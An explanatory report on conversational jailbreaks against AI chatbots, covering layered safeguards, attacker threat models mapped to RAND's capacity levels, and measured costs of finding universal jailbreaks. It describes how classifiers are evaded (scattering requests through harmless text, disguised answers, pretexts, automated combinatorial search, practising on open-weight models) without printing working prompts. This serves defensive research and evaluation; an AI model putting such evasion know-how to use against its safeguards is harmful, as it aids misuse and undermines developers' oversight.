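# Conversational jailbreaking: the attackers an AI system faces and how strong its defence must be

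## What a conversational jailbreak is and what a threat model contains

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents to the public build them to withhold certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or working malware. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give that help anyway. In a conversational jailbreak, the attacker, or software acting for the attacker, sends messages to the system and reads its replies, but has no other access to it. Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect this misuse, such as training the model to refuse and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. How strong they need to be depends on the attacker. A curious teenager and an intelligence service can both message the same chatbot, and a defence that stops the teenager may barely slow the intelligence service.

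### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Definitions of a jailbreak vary in breadth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, applies the word to prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any unusual way of prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards, which would include a trick that gets past only the filters around the model. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has the widest definition, which also covers changes to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). Someone who can change the weights has quite different means from someone who can only type, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

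Many jailbreaks yield a single bad answer. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models for the British government's AI Security Institute, contrasts it with a model that says something toxic as a one-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why the difference matters most when the attacker is not an expert. A person who can't tell correct chemistry from incorrect needs reliable answers. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the method has to work on nearly every question that comes up, and the answers have to be specific enough to carry out a laboratory procedure. A method that meets all these conditions in effect gives the attacker an unsafeguarded model, which is a version that developers keep for research and testing and that has no refusal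 training or classifiers.

Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Sharma's team required answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unsafeguarded model gives. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked eight questions and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained answers to more than five. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reserves "universal" for methods that work across a wide variety of harmful requests. It treats a method confined to one dangerous field as more limited, though that method could be universal by Sharma's definition. Two developers who both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak may therefore be making different claims.

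Getting an AI system to answer one harmful question can be much easier than getting it to answer a whole set. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge that tested an earlier version of the company's filters with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight.

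### What a conversational jailbreak is not

Prompt injection is hostile text hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is usually the victim. The model should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden text, whereas in a jailbreak it should refuse the user's request. OpenAI calls the hidden-text attack "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user tries to override instructions from the company that built the application. Direct prompt injection resembles jailbreaking, but its aim can be harmless, such as getting a shop's assistant to write a poem.

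Someone who breaks in and copies a model's weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't apply. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore leaves protection against model theft out of its account of misuse safeguards. No one needs to steal an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run.

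Anyone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses. This requires training data and computing power, but no persuasion. One countermeasure is to leave hazardous material out of the original training data, so that removing the refusals exposes less of it. The AI Security Institute found that this worked in open-weight protein models, but might not last once someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data).

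The hardest case to separate from a jailbreak is an honest request on a dual-use subject, where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. A consultant hired by a bank to break into its network needs much the same help as a thief. In its notes on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A user can state both in the request, but an attacker may send exactly the same words as a pretext (a false identity or purpose that makes a request look legitimate). Anthropic chose to block the high-risk group for everybody, along with a large share of the low-risk group as a "safety margin". These blocks also stop honest users, such as penetration testers, who aren't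 attempting a jailbreak.

### The safeguards in the order a message meets them

Before the first message, the provider can run **account checks** on who holds the account and how the holder has behaved so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic vets organisations by hand before exempting them from some filters, an arrangement known as trusted access. The provider can't tell from these checks what the user will ask next, and the checks fail if the user isn't the account holder. For this second reason, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, the passwords that software uses to access a model.

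**The input classifier** screens the message next. A classifier is a separate model that checks text, or signals from inside the main model, for forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on artificial examples they generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. An input classifier can stop a plain request before the main model starts to reply, and Sharma's team also trained theirs to block attempts to set up a coded exchange. However, an input classifier doesn't check the reply. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers got harmful requests past one by scattering them through harmless material, so that the danger became apparent only once the model began to reply.

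**The model's training to refuse** applies to the whole conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on exchanges about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. But training produces a tendency to refuse, which the right wording can overcome, and the model cannot check what users say about themselves. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

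How a developer runs such a test matters as much as the score. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies. In its adaptive tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model resists all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the model's chance of resisting them all would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 200 attempts on average would then have a 37% chance of resisting 200 attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula probably overestimates the model's chance against a persistent attacker.

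**The output classifier** screens the answer. The version that Sharma and colleagues built scores the text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the model produces it, and can cut the answer off midway. It can recognise a recipe for a poison regardless of how the attacker persuaded the model to write it. But it can miss a disguised answer whose meaning depends on the question, because it doesn't receive the question. The surrounding software can also fail. In Sharma's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

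Cunningham's team dealt with disguised answers by replacing the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which examines the question and answer together. Human testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. That is about half the rate, although two discoveries are too few for a firm comparison and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The new classifier also needed about 50% more computation. The final design therefore starts with a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation because it uses the main model's internal signals, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding stage. In a trial on real traffic, this design flagged one exchange in 2,000. Newer systems have thus partly replaced the sequence of input filter, model and output filter with one continuous check.

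**Monitoring across conversations** catches what these checks miss because each of them examines only one exchange at a time. A user may spread a project over weeks, with each request looking acceptable on its own. Monitoring doesn't have to keep a user waiting, so Anthropic can run more powerful classifiers offline than it can in real time. OpenAI has a system that combines safety signals from separate conversations. However, the attacker may already have the answer by the time an alarm goes off. Monitoring also depends on knowing which conversations belong together, and an attacker with ten seemingly unrelated accounts will look like ten people. Its findings still help developers repair their defences, and Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to a new jailbreak within one to ten days.

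**Bans** come last. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations before it acts against an account. OpenAI's guidance for companies that build on its models says it can block an individual user's identifier, and that a whole organisation may lose access after repeated violations. It also asks those companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The weakness of a ban is that the attacker can replace the account. This may take a few minutes for someone with a free account, and much longer for someone who spent months getting a vetted one.

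### The eight entries of a threat model

A threat model specifies who the attackers are, what they want, what resources and access they have, and what the defence must achieve. The AI Security Institute advises that when developers state what their safeguards are for, they also name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they are making.

Anthropic's report gives a worked example of a threat model, in which the attacker is a person or group with a basic scientific education who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and will need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic concludes from this that the jailbreaks that matter are those that work across the whole subject and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. Its main analysis excludes attackers who could get what they need from a short exchange, and the company concedes that its protection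 against them is lower, since stopping them would call for a different defence.

Eight entries are enough to set one attacker beside another. A casual user who wants a single forbidden answer, out of curiosity or for a dare, might look like this:

| Entry | What it records | The casual user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The help sought, and how much of it | One answer that the system refuses to give |
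| People and skill | Number of attackers, and their expertise in the subject and in language models | One person with no special training in either |
| Money | Spending on accounts, computing and labour | Nothing, or one monthly subscription |
| Time | Hours at the keyboard, and how long the project can run | Minutes, perhaps an evening |
| Access | The way into the system, and any exemptions | An ordinary account, with replies and refusals as the only feedback |
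| Knowledge of the defence | Familiarity with the safeguards and their gaps | Whatever people have posted online |
| Tolerance for being caught | The cost of a ban, exposure or prosecution to the attacker | Indifferent to losing a free account, but frightened of the police |
| Alternatives to this system | Other routes to the same help | A search engine, a less guarded chatbot or an open-weight model |

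The last entry can determine whether a jailbreak matters at all. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021, before the flaw was public. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

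Knowledge of the defence can make up for almost everything a casual user lacks. Without any skill, they can copy from a forum a universal jailbreak that may have taken an expert days to find. When Anthropic wrote its report in 2025, many widely known universal jailbreaks worked on most models without classifiers, and the company judged a publicly available jailbreak to be the most important threat it faced. A system meant to withstand casual users therefore has to withstand the best published attack.

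Other attackers fill in the same entries differently. An automated attack system is software that opens conversations, reads the replies and keeps trying without a person's involvement. A professional social engineer makes a living by deceiving people into handing over information or access, usually under a pretext, and can try the same methods on a model. A state-sponsored group has a government's money or protection, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group. An insider is someone, such as an employee or contractor, whose job already provides access that other attackers would have to gain.

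## Ranking attackers by people, money, time and access

The eight entries describe an attacker, but they don't make it easy to see which of two attackers is stronger. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, provides a five-step scale for that comparison. It calls the steps operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, money, time and starting access behind a single operation.

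### RAND's five levels

| Level | People | Budget | Duration | Starting access and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the organisation |
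| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Several months | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access from the start |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including intelligence gathering | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
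| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Up to $1 billion | Years | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

These figures are rough ceilings. They describe operations rather than organisations, so a low-priority attack by a capable hacking group counts as OC2. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Knowing that a government is behind an attack is therefore not enough to determine its level.

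The budget per person rises from $1,000 at OC1 to $10,000 at OC2 and $100,000 at OC3, stays at $100,000 at OC4, and reaches $1 million at OC5. An OC4 operation therefore has no more money per person than a large criminal gang. Its advantages are ten times as many people, more time, and things that a government can provide but a gang can't buy, such as protection from prosecution.

RAND places insiders in OC3, even though a disgruntled employee may have little money and no hacking skill, because robust protection against an insider takes about as much investment as robust protection against a syndicate. The protective measures overlap only partly. This placement fits poorly with RAND's rule that each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. Taken literally, the rule would give every OC4 operation a senior researcher's access. RAND's experts did not treat insider access as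 certain in their estimates. For an average technology company with basic security, they gave an OC4 operation a 60–80% chance of succeeding through bribery and a 40–60% chance of getting its own candidate hired.

### What carries over to a conversation

RAND built the scale to rank attackers who want to steal a model's weights, and its report does not cover misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. Much of what separates the upper levels is useless in a conversation. RAND estimates that an OC5 operation has a 60–80% chance of getting into a network with no outside connection, while an amateur has at most a 20% chance. Neither needs that skill to ask a chatbot a question, and both use the same interface and face the same classifiers, however much money they have.

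RAND's estimates for social engineering are much closer together. The experts gave amateurs a 40–60% chance of success, OC2 operations 60–80%, and everyone above that more than 80%. These estimates are for fooling employees and can't be transferred to models, but they suggest that a large budget adds less when the attack consists of talking.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It applied the five levels to the theft of AI companies' techniques and design know-how, which an employee can reveal in conversation. The experts consulted rated threats that work through people as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The report is also a useful precedent for adapting the scale, because it kept the description of the attackers but revised the list of attacks, ending with 44 routes, six of them specific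 to know-how. A scale for jailbreaks can likewise keep the people, budgets and durations, but someone has to work out again which attacks they make possible.

The most obvious thing an attacker can buy is more attempts. A model that fails once in 200 independent attempts has only a 0.7% chance of resisting 1,000 of them. Even at a dollar a message, an OC1 budget would cover all 1,000, so the price of messages is unlikely to hold an amateur back. A ban is a more serious obstacle, and a larger budget helps an attacker get around it by paying for replacement accounts.

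A less reliable jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who hires subject experts. Unlike a novice, a chemist can spot a wrong answer, fill a gap and make use of a partial reply. But a chemist also needs less help from the model, so the jailbreak is less valuable to that attacker.

With enough computing power, an attacker can run other models to write and revise the attacks. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 papers on attacks and defences and reports tests of 20 of the attacks against 11 models. In those tests, an attack's success varied with the model chosen to assist the attacker. Two people using the same published method may therefore get different results if one has a better assistant model.

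Finally, attackers with money and skill can practise on open-weight models, where nobody can ban them. Hong's team classifies attacks by access: black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs, grey-box attackers also get some extra signals, such as the probabilities of words, and white-box attackers can inspect the model's parameters. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot by conversation is a black-box attacker, but can have white-box access to an open-weight substitute. Some of the methods in the review use a substitute to estimate where the target will refuse, so they send the target fewer queries. This practice is incomplete, though, because a downloaded model doesn't come with the provider's private classifiers or monitoring.

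Time transfers less well than money as a measure from weight theft to jailbreaking. RAND points out that a state pays far less for each new attack than the attack's full cost suggests, because it can reuse its tools. A universal jailbreak is also reusable, but the developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards during the operation. An attacker with a year to spend may therefore have to keep finding new jailbreaks, whereas a thief who copies the weights has to succeed only once.

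### Means, resources and access

The four attackers introduced earlier alongside the casual user don't belong on a single scale, because they are defined by different things. Automation and persuasion are means of attack, state sponsorship is a source of resources, and insider status is a form of access. One operation can have all four. For example, an intelligence service could recruit an employee of a company that has trusted access to a model. The employee could pass on the company's account, which is exempt from some filters. Software could then run thousands of conversations through the account, each opening with a pretext that a professional social engineer wrote.

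The table below gives a typical case of each attacker working alone. The entries are illustrative judgements. The state group's headcounts, budgets and durations, and the social engineer's budget, come from RAND's levels.

| Entry | Casual user | Automated attack system | Professional social engineer | State-sponsored group | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | One forbidden answer | Whatever the operator sets, often many answers | Material for fraud, or access to sell | Espionage, sabotage or weapons work | Profit, revenge or another party's orders |
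| **People and skill** | One untrained person | One operator, perhaps with little skill | One or a few people, expert in deception | 100 specialists, or 1,000 for a top priority | Usually one person who knows the organisation |
| **Money** | Nothing, or one subscription | The price of computing and messages | Up to about $10,000 | Up to $10 million, or $1 billion for a top priority | Little, unless someone else is paying |
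| **Time** | Minutes, perhaps an evening | Hours or days without a break | Days or weeks | A year or more | As long as the job lasts |
| **Access** | An ordinary account | Ordinary accounts, perhaps many at once | An ordinary account, or one obtained by deceit | Many accounts, some stolen or vetted | An exempt account, internal tools or an unsafeguarded model |
| **Knowledge of the defence** | Whatever people have posted online | What the operator supplies, plus what refusals reveal | A feel for which stories get a hearing | Its own research, tested on open-weight models | First-hand knowledge of the checks and their gaps |
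| **Tolerance for being caught** | Indifferent to a ban, afraid of the police | The operator can lose many accounts | Treats bans as a business cost, but fears prosecution | Legal cover at home, though exposure can end the operation | Low, since a job and perhaps liberty are at stake |
| **Alternatives to this system** | A search engine, a less guarded chatbot or an open-weight model | Another model, with the same software | Deceiving people directly | Its own experts and privately run models | Copying files, or selling the access |

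No single ranking of the attackers holds on every measure. The state group has the most people and money, but the insider may have better access and knows more about the defence. The casual user is weakest on almost every measure but worries less about losing an account than an insider does about losing a job. RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale to allow rough comparison. That may be reasonable for theft of weights, since a large operation can usually obtain what it lacks. It works less well for jailbreaks, where one exempt account can be more useful than a hundred skilled people with ordinary accounts.

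Some attackers can still be placed roughly on the OC scale. The casual user falls below OC1, which assumes some professional expertise. A social engineer working alone resembles OC2, but is skilled in deception rather than computing. A state group's routine work belongs in OC4. An automated attack system has no level of its own, because a hobbyist and an intelligence service can run the same program. The discussion of state-sponsored groups covers the claim that cheap AI has closed the gap between those two.

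### Which attackers the developers plan for

Anthropic designs its main defences against misuse for attackers well below the level of a state. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its ASL-3 deployment standard mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons and attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a package of safeguards that includes a deployment standard against misuse and a separate security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also says that one company alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve high robustness against misuse by states. Theft is a similar problem, since RAND pairs each of its attacker levels with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, and Anthropic cites RAND's verdict that SL5 is "currently not possible".

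Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists the capability thresholds beside the planned measures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the ASL-3 measures continue and that security must now cover insiders. He adds that the industry recommendations count a company's own chief executive among those insiders and refer to RAND's SL4. He also argues that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. On his reading, the policy shows which attackers the company has in mind but doesn't commit it to withstanding them.

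Anthropic's earlier policy treated insiders differently. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required the ASL-3 deployment standard to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, and the security standard to protect the weights against attackers other than states. Anthropic's change log shows that this version excluded two groups from the security standard: sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state had compromised. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". These exclusions no longer apply, and they concerned theft of the weights. They didn't specify how well the model's refusals and classifiers should resist an insider who simply talks to it.

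Anthropic has nevertheless begun to prepare for stronger jailbreakers. Its bug bounty pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, but in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* Anthropic concedes that it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than such methods can simulate. It set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined, and reports that it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic hoped that this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored groups with large teams. Matching the bounty's participants is a lower bar than that, however. Hundreds of bounty hunters may outnumber an OC4 operation, but they don't have its year of full-time work, its intelligence gathering or its legal cover.

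OpenAI's documents start from the harm a model could enable. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need against severe harm and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a level, it's hard to work out how strong an attacker the safeguards should stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model as a cyber risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could have. That covers both novices who become competent and experts who become more dangerous, although the two groups would put very different demands on a defence. OpenAI's approach may change soon,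 as the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, a model reaches the first threshold for weapons when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The framework recommends protecting the model's weights with measures in line with RAND's security levels.

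A threshold of this kind describes the person who would benefit from the model's help, but someone else may break the safeguards. A novice can copy a published jailbreak or pay a specialist to find one, so a developer that takes "modest resources" to mean an amateurish jailbreak will build too weak a defence.

### Attackers in research

Academic threat models restrict the attacker so that experiments can be compared. Some limit how much computing the attacker can use and how strange the text can be. Some jailbreaks consist of strings that no person would write, and finding them can take a great deal of computing. In 2024 researchers compared such attacks with fluent ones on equal terms. They used counts of word sequences in a trillion-token collection to check whether each jailbreak could plausibly occur in ordinary text. Under this restriction, attacks on modern models succeeded less often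 than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search for effective strings still did considerably better than attacks written by language models, largely by using word pairs that are rare or absent in real text.

The restriction to natural text reflects a real defence, since a provider can filter out gibberish. But it doesn't distinguish between attackers, because a casual user and a state can both write natural sentences. A filter for odd text also does nothing against a well-written pretext.

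Hong's team records more of the attacker's circumstances. Its platform, PromptSecurity, stores each experiment in machine-readable form as a combination of the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of questions and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. The evaluation protocol also covers the attacker's access, the assisting model and the number of queries allowed. This detail matters because the rankings are fragile. The apparent advantage of one category of attack over another could reverse when the researchers left out a single method. Some models looked safe only because they failed to carry out a disguised request, which a more capable model might have managed. The main tests used a single turn, so they don't measure an attacker who builds up to a request over a long conversation.

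Neither a limit on odd text nor a count of queries includes the cost of being banned. A query budget counts the thousandth attempt the same as the first, as if the provider had learned nothing about the account in between. A simple model can include the cost of bans by assuming that each attempt costs *q*, succeeds with probability *p*, and leads to a ban with probability *b*, after which a new account costs *R*. If the attempts are independent, one success costs roughly (*q* + *bR*)/*p* on average.

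As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in 200 times. Without bans, a success costs about $2. If one attempt in 20 leads to a ban and a new account costs $20, the cost per success rises to about $200, which an OC1 budget still covers. If the attacker needs a vetted account that takes $5,000 worth of effort to replace, a success costs about $50,000, which is five times an OC2 operation's budget but a twentieth of an OC3 syndicate's.

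## What it costs to break a system's safeguards

The example of banned accounts used invented figures for how often an attempt succeeds and what it costs, but two organisations have published measured figures. The AI Security Institute reports expert-hours, the time skilled testers need to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reports the dollar cost of the messages its software sends before it finds one. Hours are the better guide to attackers who work by hand and learn from each refusal, while dollars are the better guide to those who leave a program running. Hours can be converted into dollars by assuming a wage. At $200 an hour, a day of expert work costs $1,600, more than the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 attacker for a whole operation.

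### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. They needed only 10 minutes for the older model, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The newer model required a new attack, which performed about as well but took more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

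This is real progress, though from a very low base, and seven hours is still only a working day. The two times measure somewhat different things, because ten minutes is the time it takes to look up an attack and try it, whereas the seven hours went into inventing one. The shorter time is therefore mostly evidence that the developer hadn't kept up with published jailbreaks. If somebody published the new attack, breaking the newer model would also take minutes until its developer fixed the gap.

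How long a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. Davies, whose team at the institute carries out these tests, says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The gaps between companies are similar, with some of the latest models taking around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies attributes this to how much each company has invested in particular defences, such as separate classifiers for the subjects that worry it most. General capability seems to help much less. In a public competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands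 a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration fault. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before those changes.

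The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of that model's policy, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. An ordinary attacker has to infer all of this from refusals.

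These times also exclude the testers' training. Davies's team had been attacking models for two years when he gave his talk, and OpenAI says that many of its outside testers reuse their techniques from one launch to the next. An attack that takes them six hours could take weeks for a competent programmer who has never tried to jailbreak a model. Nobody has published the comparison that would settle this, in which equally skilled people attack the same system with and without the privileged access.

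However, the figures may make a defence look stronger than it is against a well-staffed attacker. Testers can stop once they have a jailbreak to report. RAND's OC3 syndicate has ten experienced professionals for several months, or thousands of working hours, so a defence that takes an expert seven hours to break would use up a tiny part of its time.

Developers sometimes publish much larger numbers. The full title of Sharma and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming", or testing by people who play the attacker. Such a total includes the time of everyone who failed, whereas the institute's six or seven hours are how long one practised team took to succeed. A fair comparison would divide the total by the number of universal jailbreaks the testers found. If they found none, the total is only a minimum for the time needed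 to find one.

Anthropic's public challenge of 2025, which also tested an early version of these classifiers, shows how widely attackers' success can vary. Only about 1.2% of the participants who got past the filters on the first question got past them on all eight. A defence that gave each attacker an independent 1.2% chance would stop almost any one person, but a developer facing 100 attackers would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one succeed. One success is enough because the attacker can publish the method. The effort a typical attacker would need is therefore a poor guide to how long a defence will last in public.

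### FAR.AI's search for cheap jailbreaks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI looked for attacks that need neither a practised team nor privileged access. In June and July 2026, it tried 1,500 static attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team assembled the attacks from 67 techniques: 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways of disguising the text and 6 fixed follow-up messages. It adapted most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, rewriting them because it expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate in public.

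These techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The team's software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The harmful requests came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosives, and cybersecurity. There were 72 in each domain. Half asked for specific technical details without stating a purpose, and half were openly harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team worked in three stages, treating each model and domain separately:

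1. Every attack faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and the team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

The screening stage is lenient enough that it rejects few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 out of 8.

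| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000, if one exists |

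An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. The tester's experience raised the success rate about 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini. The combinations of model and domain that were weakest against random attacks were also weakest against expert-built ones, so the tester's experience did not uncover new kinds of weakness. Random search is therefore a fair way to find out which models are weak, but it overstates how many attempts an experienced attacker needs. An experienced attacker would usually break Grok 4.5 on the first or second attempt.

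Newer models did not always do better. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although the biological ones that the expert had found in the older model were gone. Testing found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the models that followed them. Timm's team links the strength of the Claude and GPT safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which at Anthropic included deploying Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025. The results cover only two weeks of testing, and the team plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models.

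The technical results fit the institute's finding that companies guard biology much more closely than other subjects. Neither the random nor the expert-built attacks included a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, which contradicts the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from that model in every domain. Random search found no such jailbreak for Gemini either. Biology was also the only domain in which all four companies blocked most plain requests before the model produced any text. They blocked 81% to 100% of these requests, whereas in cybersecurity Gemini and Grok blocked none at that point.

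FAR.AI's scoring may have contributed, however. It used a language model to judge whether each answer complied with the request, kept to the subject and contained enough harmful detail. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that this judge had missed 20 of 60 successful biological jailbreaks. Such misses made the bar higher than 75% in practice, and higher in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11%. If the judge missed a third of the successful answers from every biological attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, though, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did clear the bar in biology.

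Misjudged answers are a less likely explanation for the zeros of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the reviewers ultimately found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

### From success rates to dollars

Without bans, the earlier formula for the cost of one success reduces to *c*/*p*, where *p* is now the share of candidate attacks that work and *c* is the cost of testing each one. For Grok 4.5, *p* is 0.063, so an attacker who picks candidates at random needs to test about 16 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI's figure of $58 per success implies a total of about $3,650 for 1,000 candidates, or $3.65 each. For Gemini, one candidate in 56 worked, and each cost about $5 to test.

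Even if no candidate works, the trials put an upper limit on *p*. The chance of no success in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, there is therefore 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work, so the expected cost is at least about 333*c*. If testing a candidate cost $5, as it did for Gemini, the minimum would be about $1,700.

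Since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, FAR.AI's random search is compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 among the combinations it could have tried. The expert's 500 failed combinations make this less likely. By the same reasoning, they limit the expert's success rate to about 0.6%. If experience raised the success rate 12-fold, as it did against Grok, the rate for random attacks would be below about 0.05%. It is unknown whether experience helps as much against a strong defence. The calculation also applies only to this collection of techniques, and an attacker may have others.

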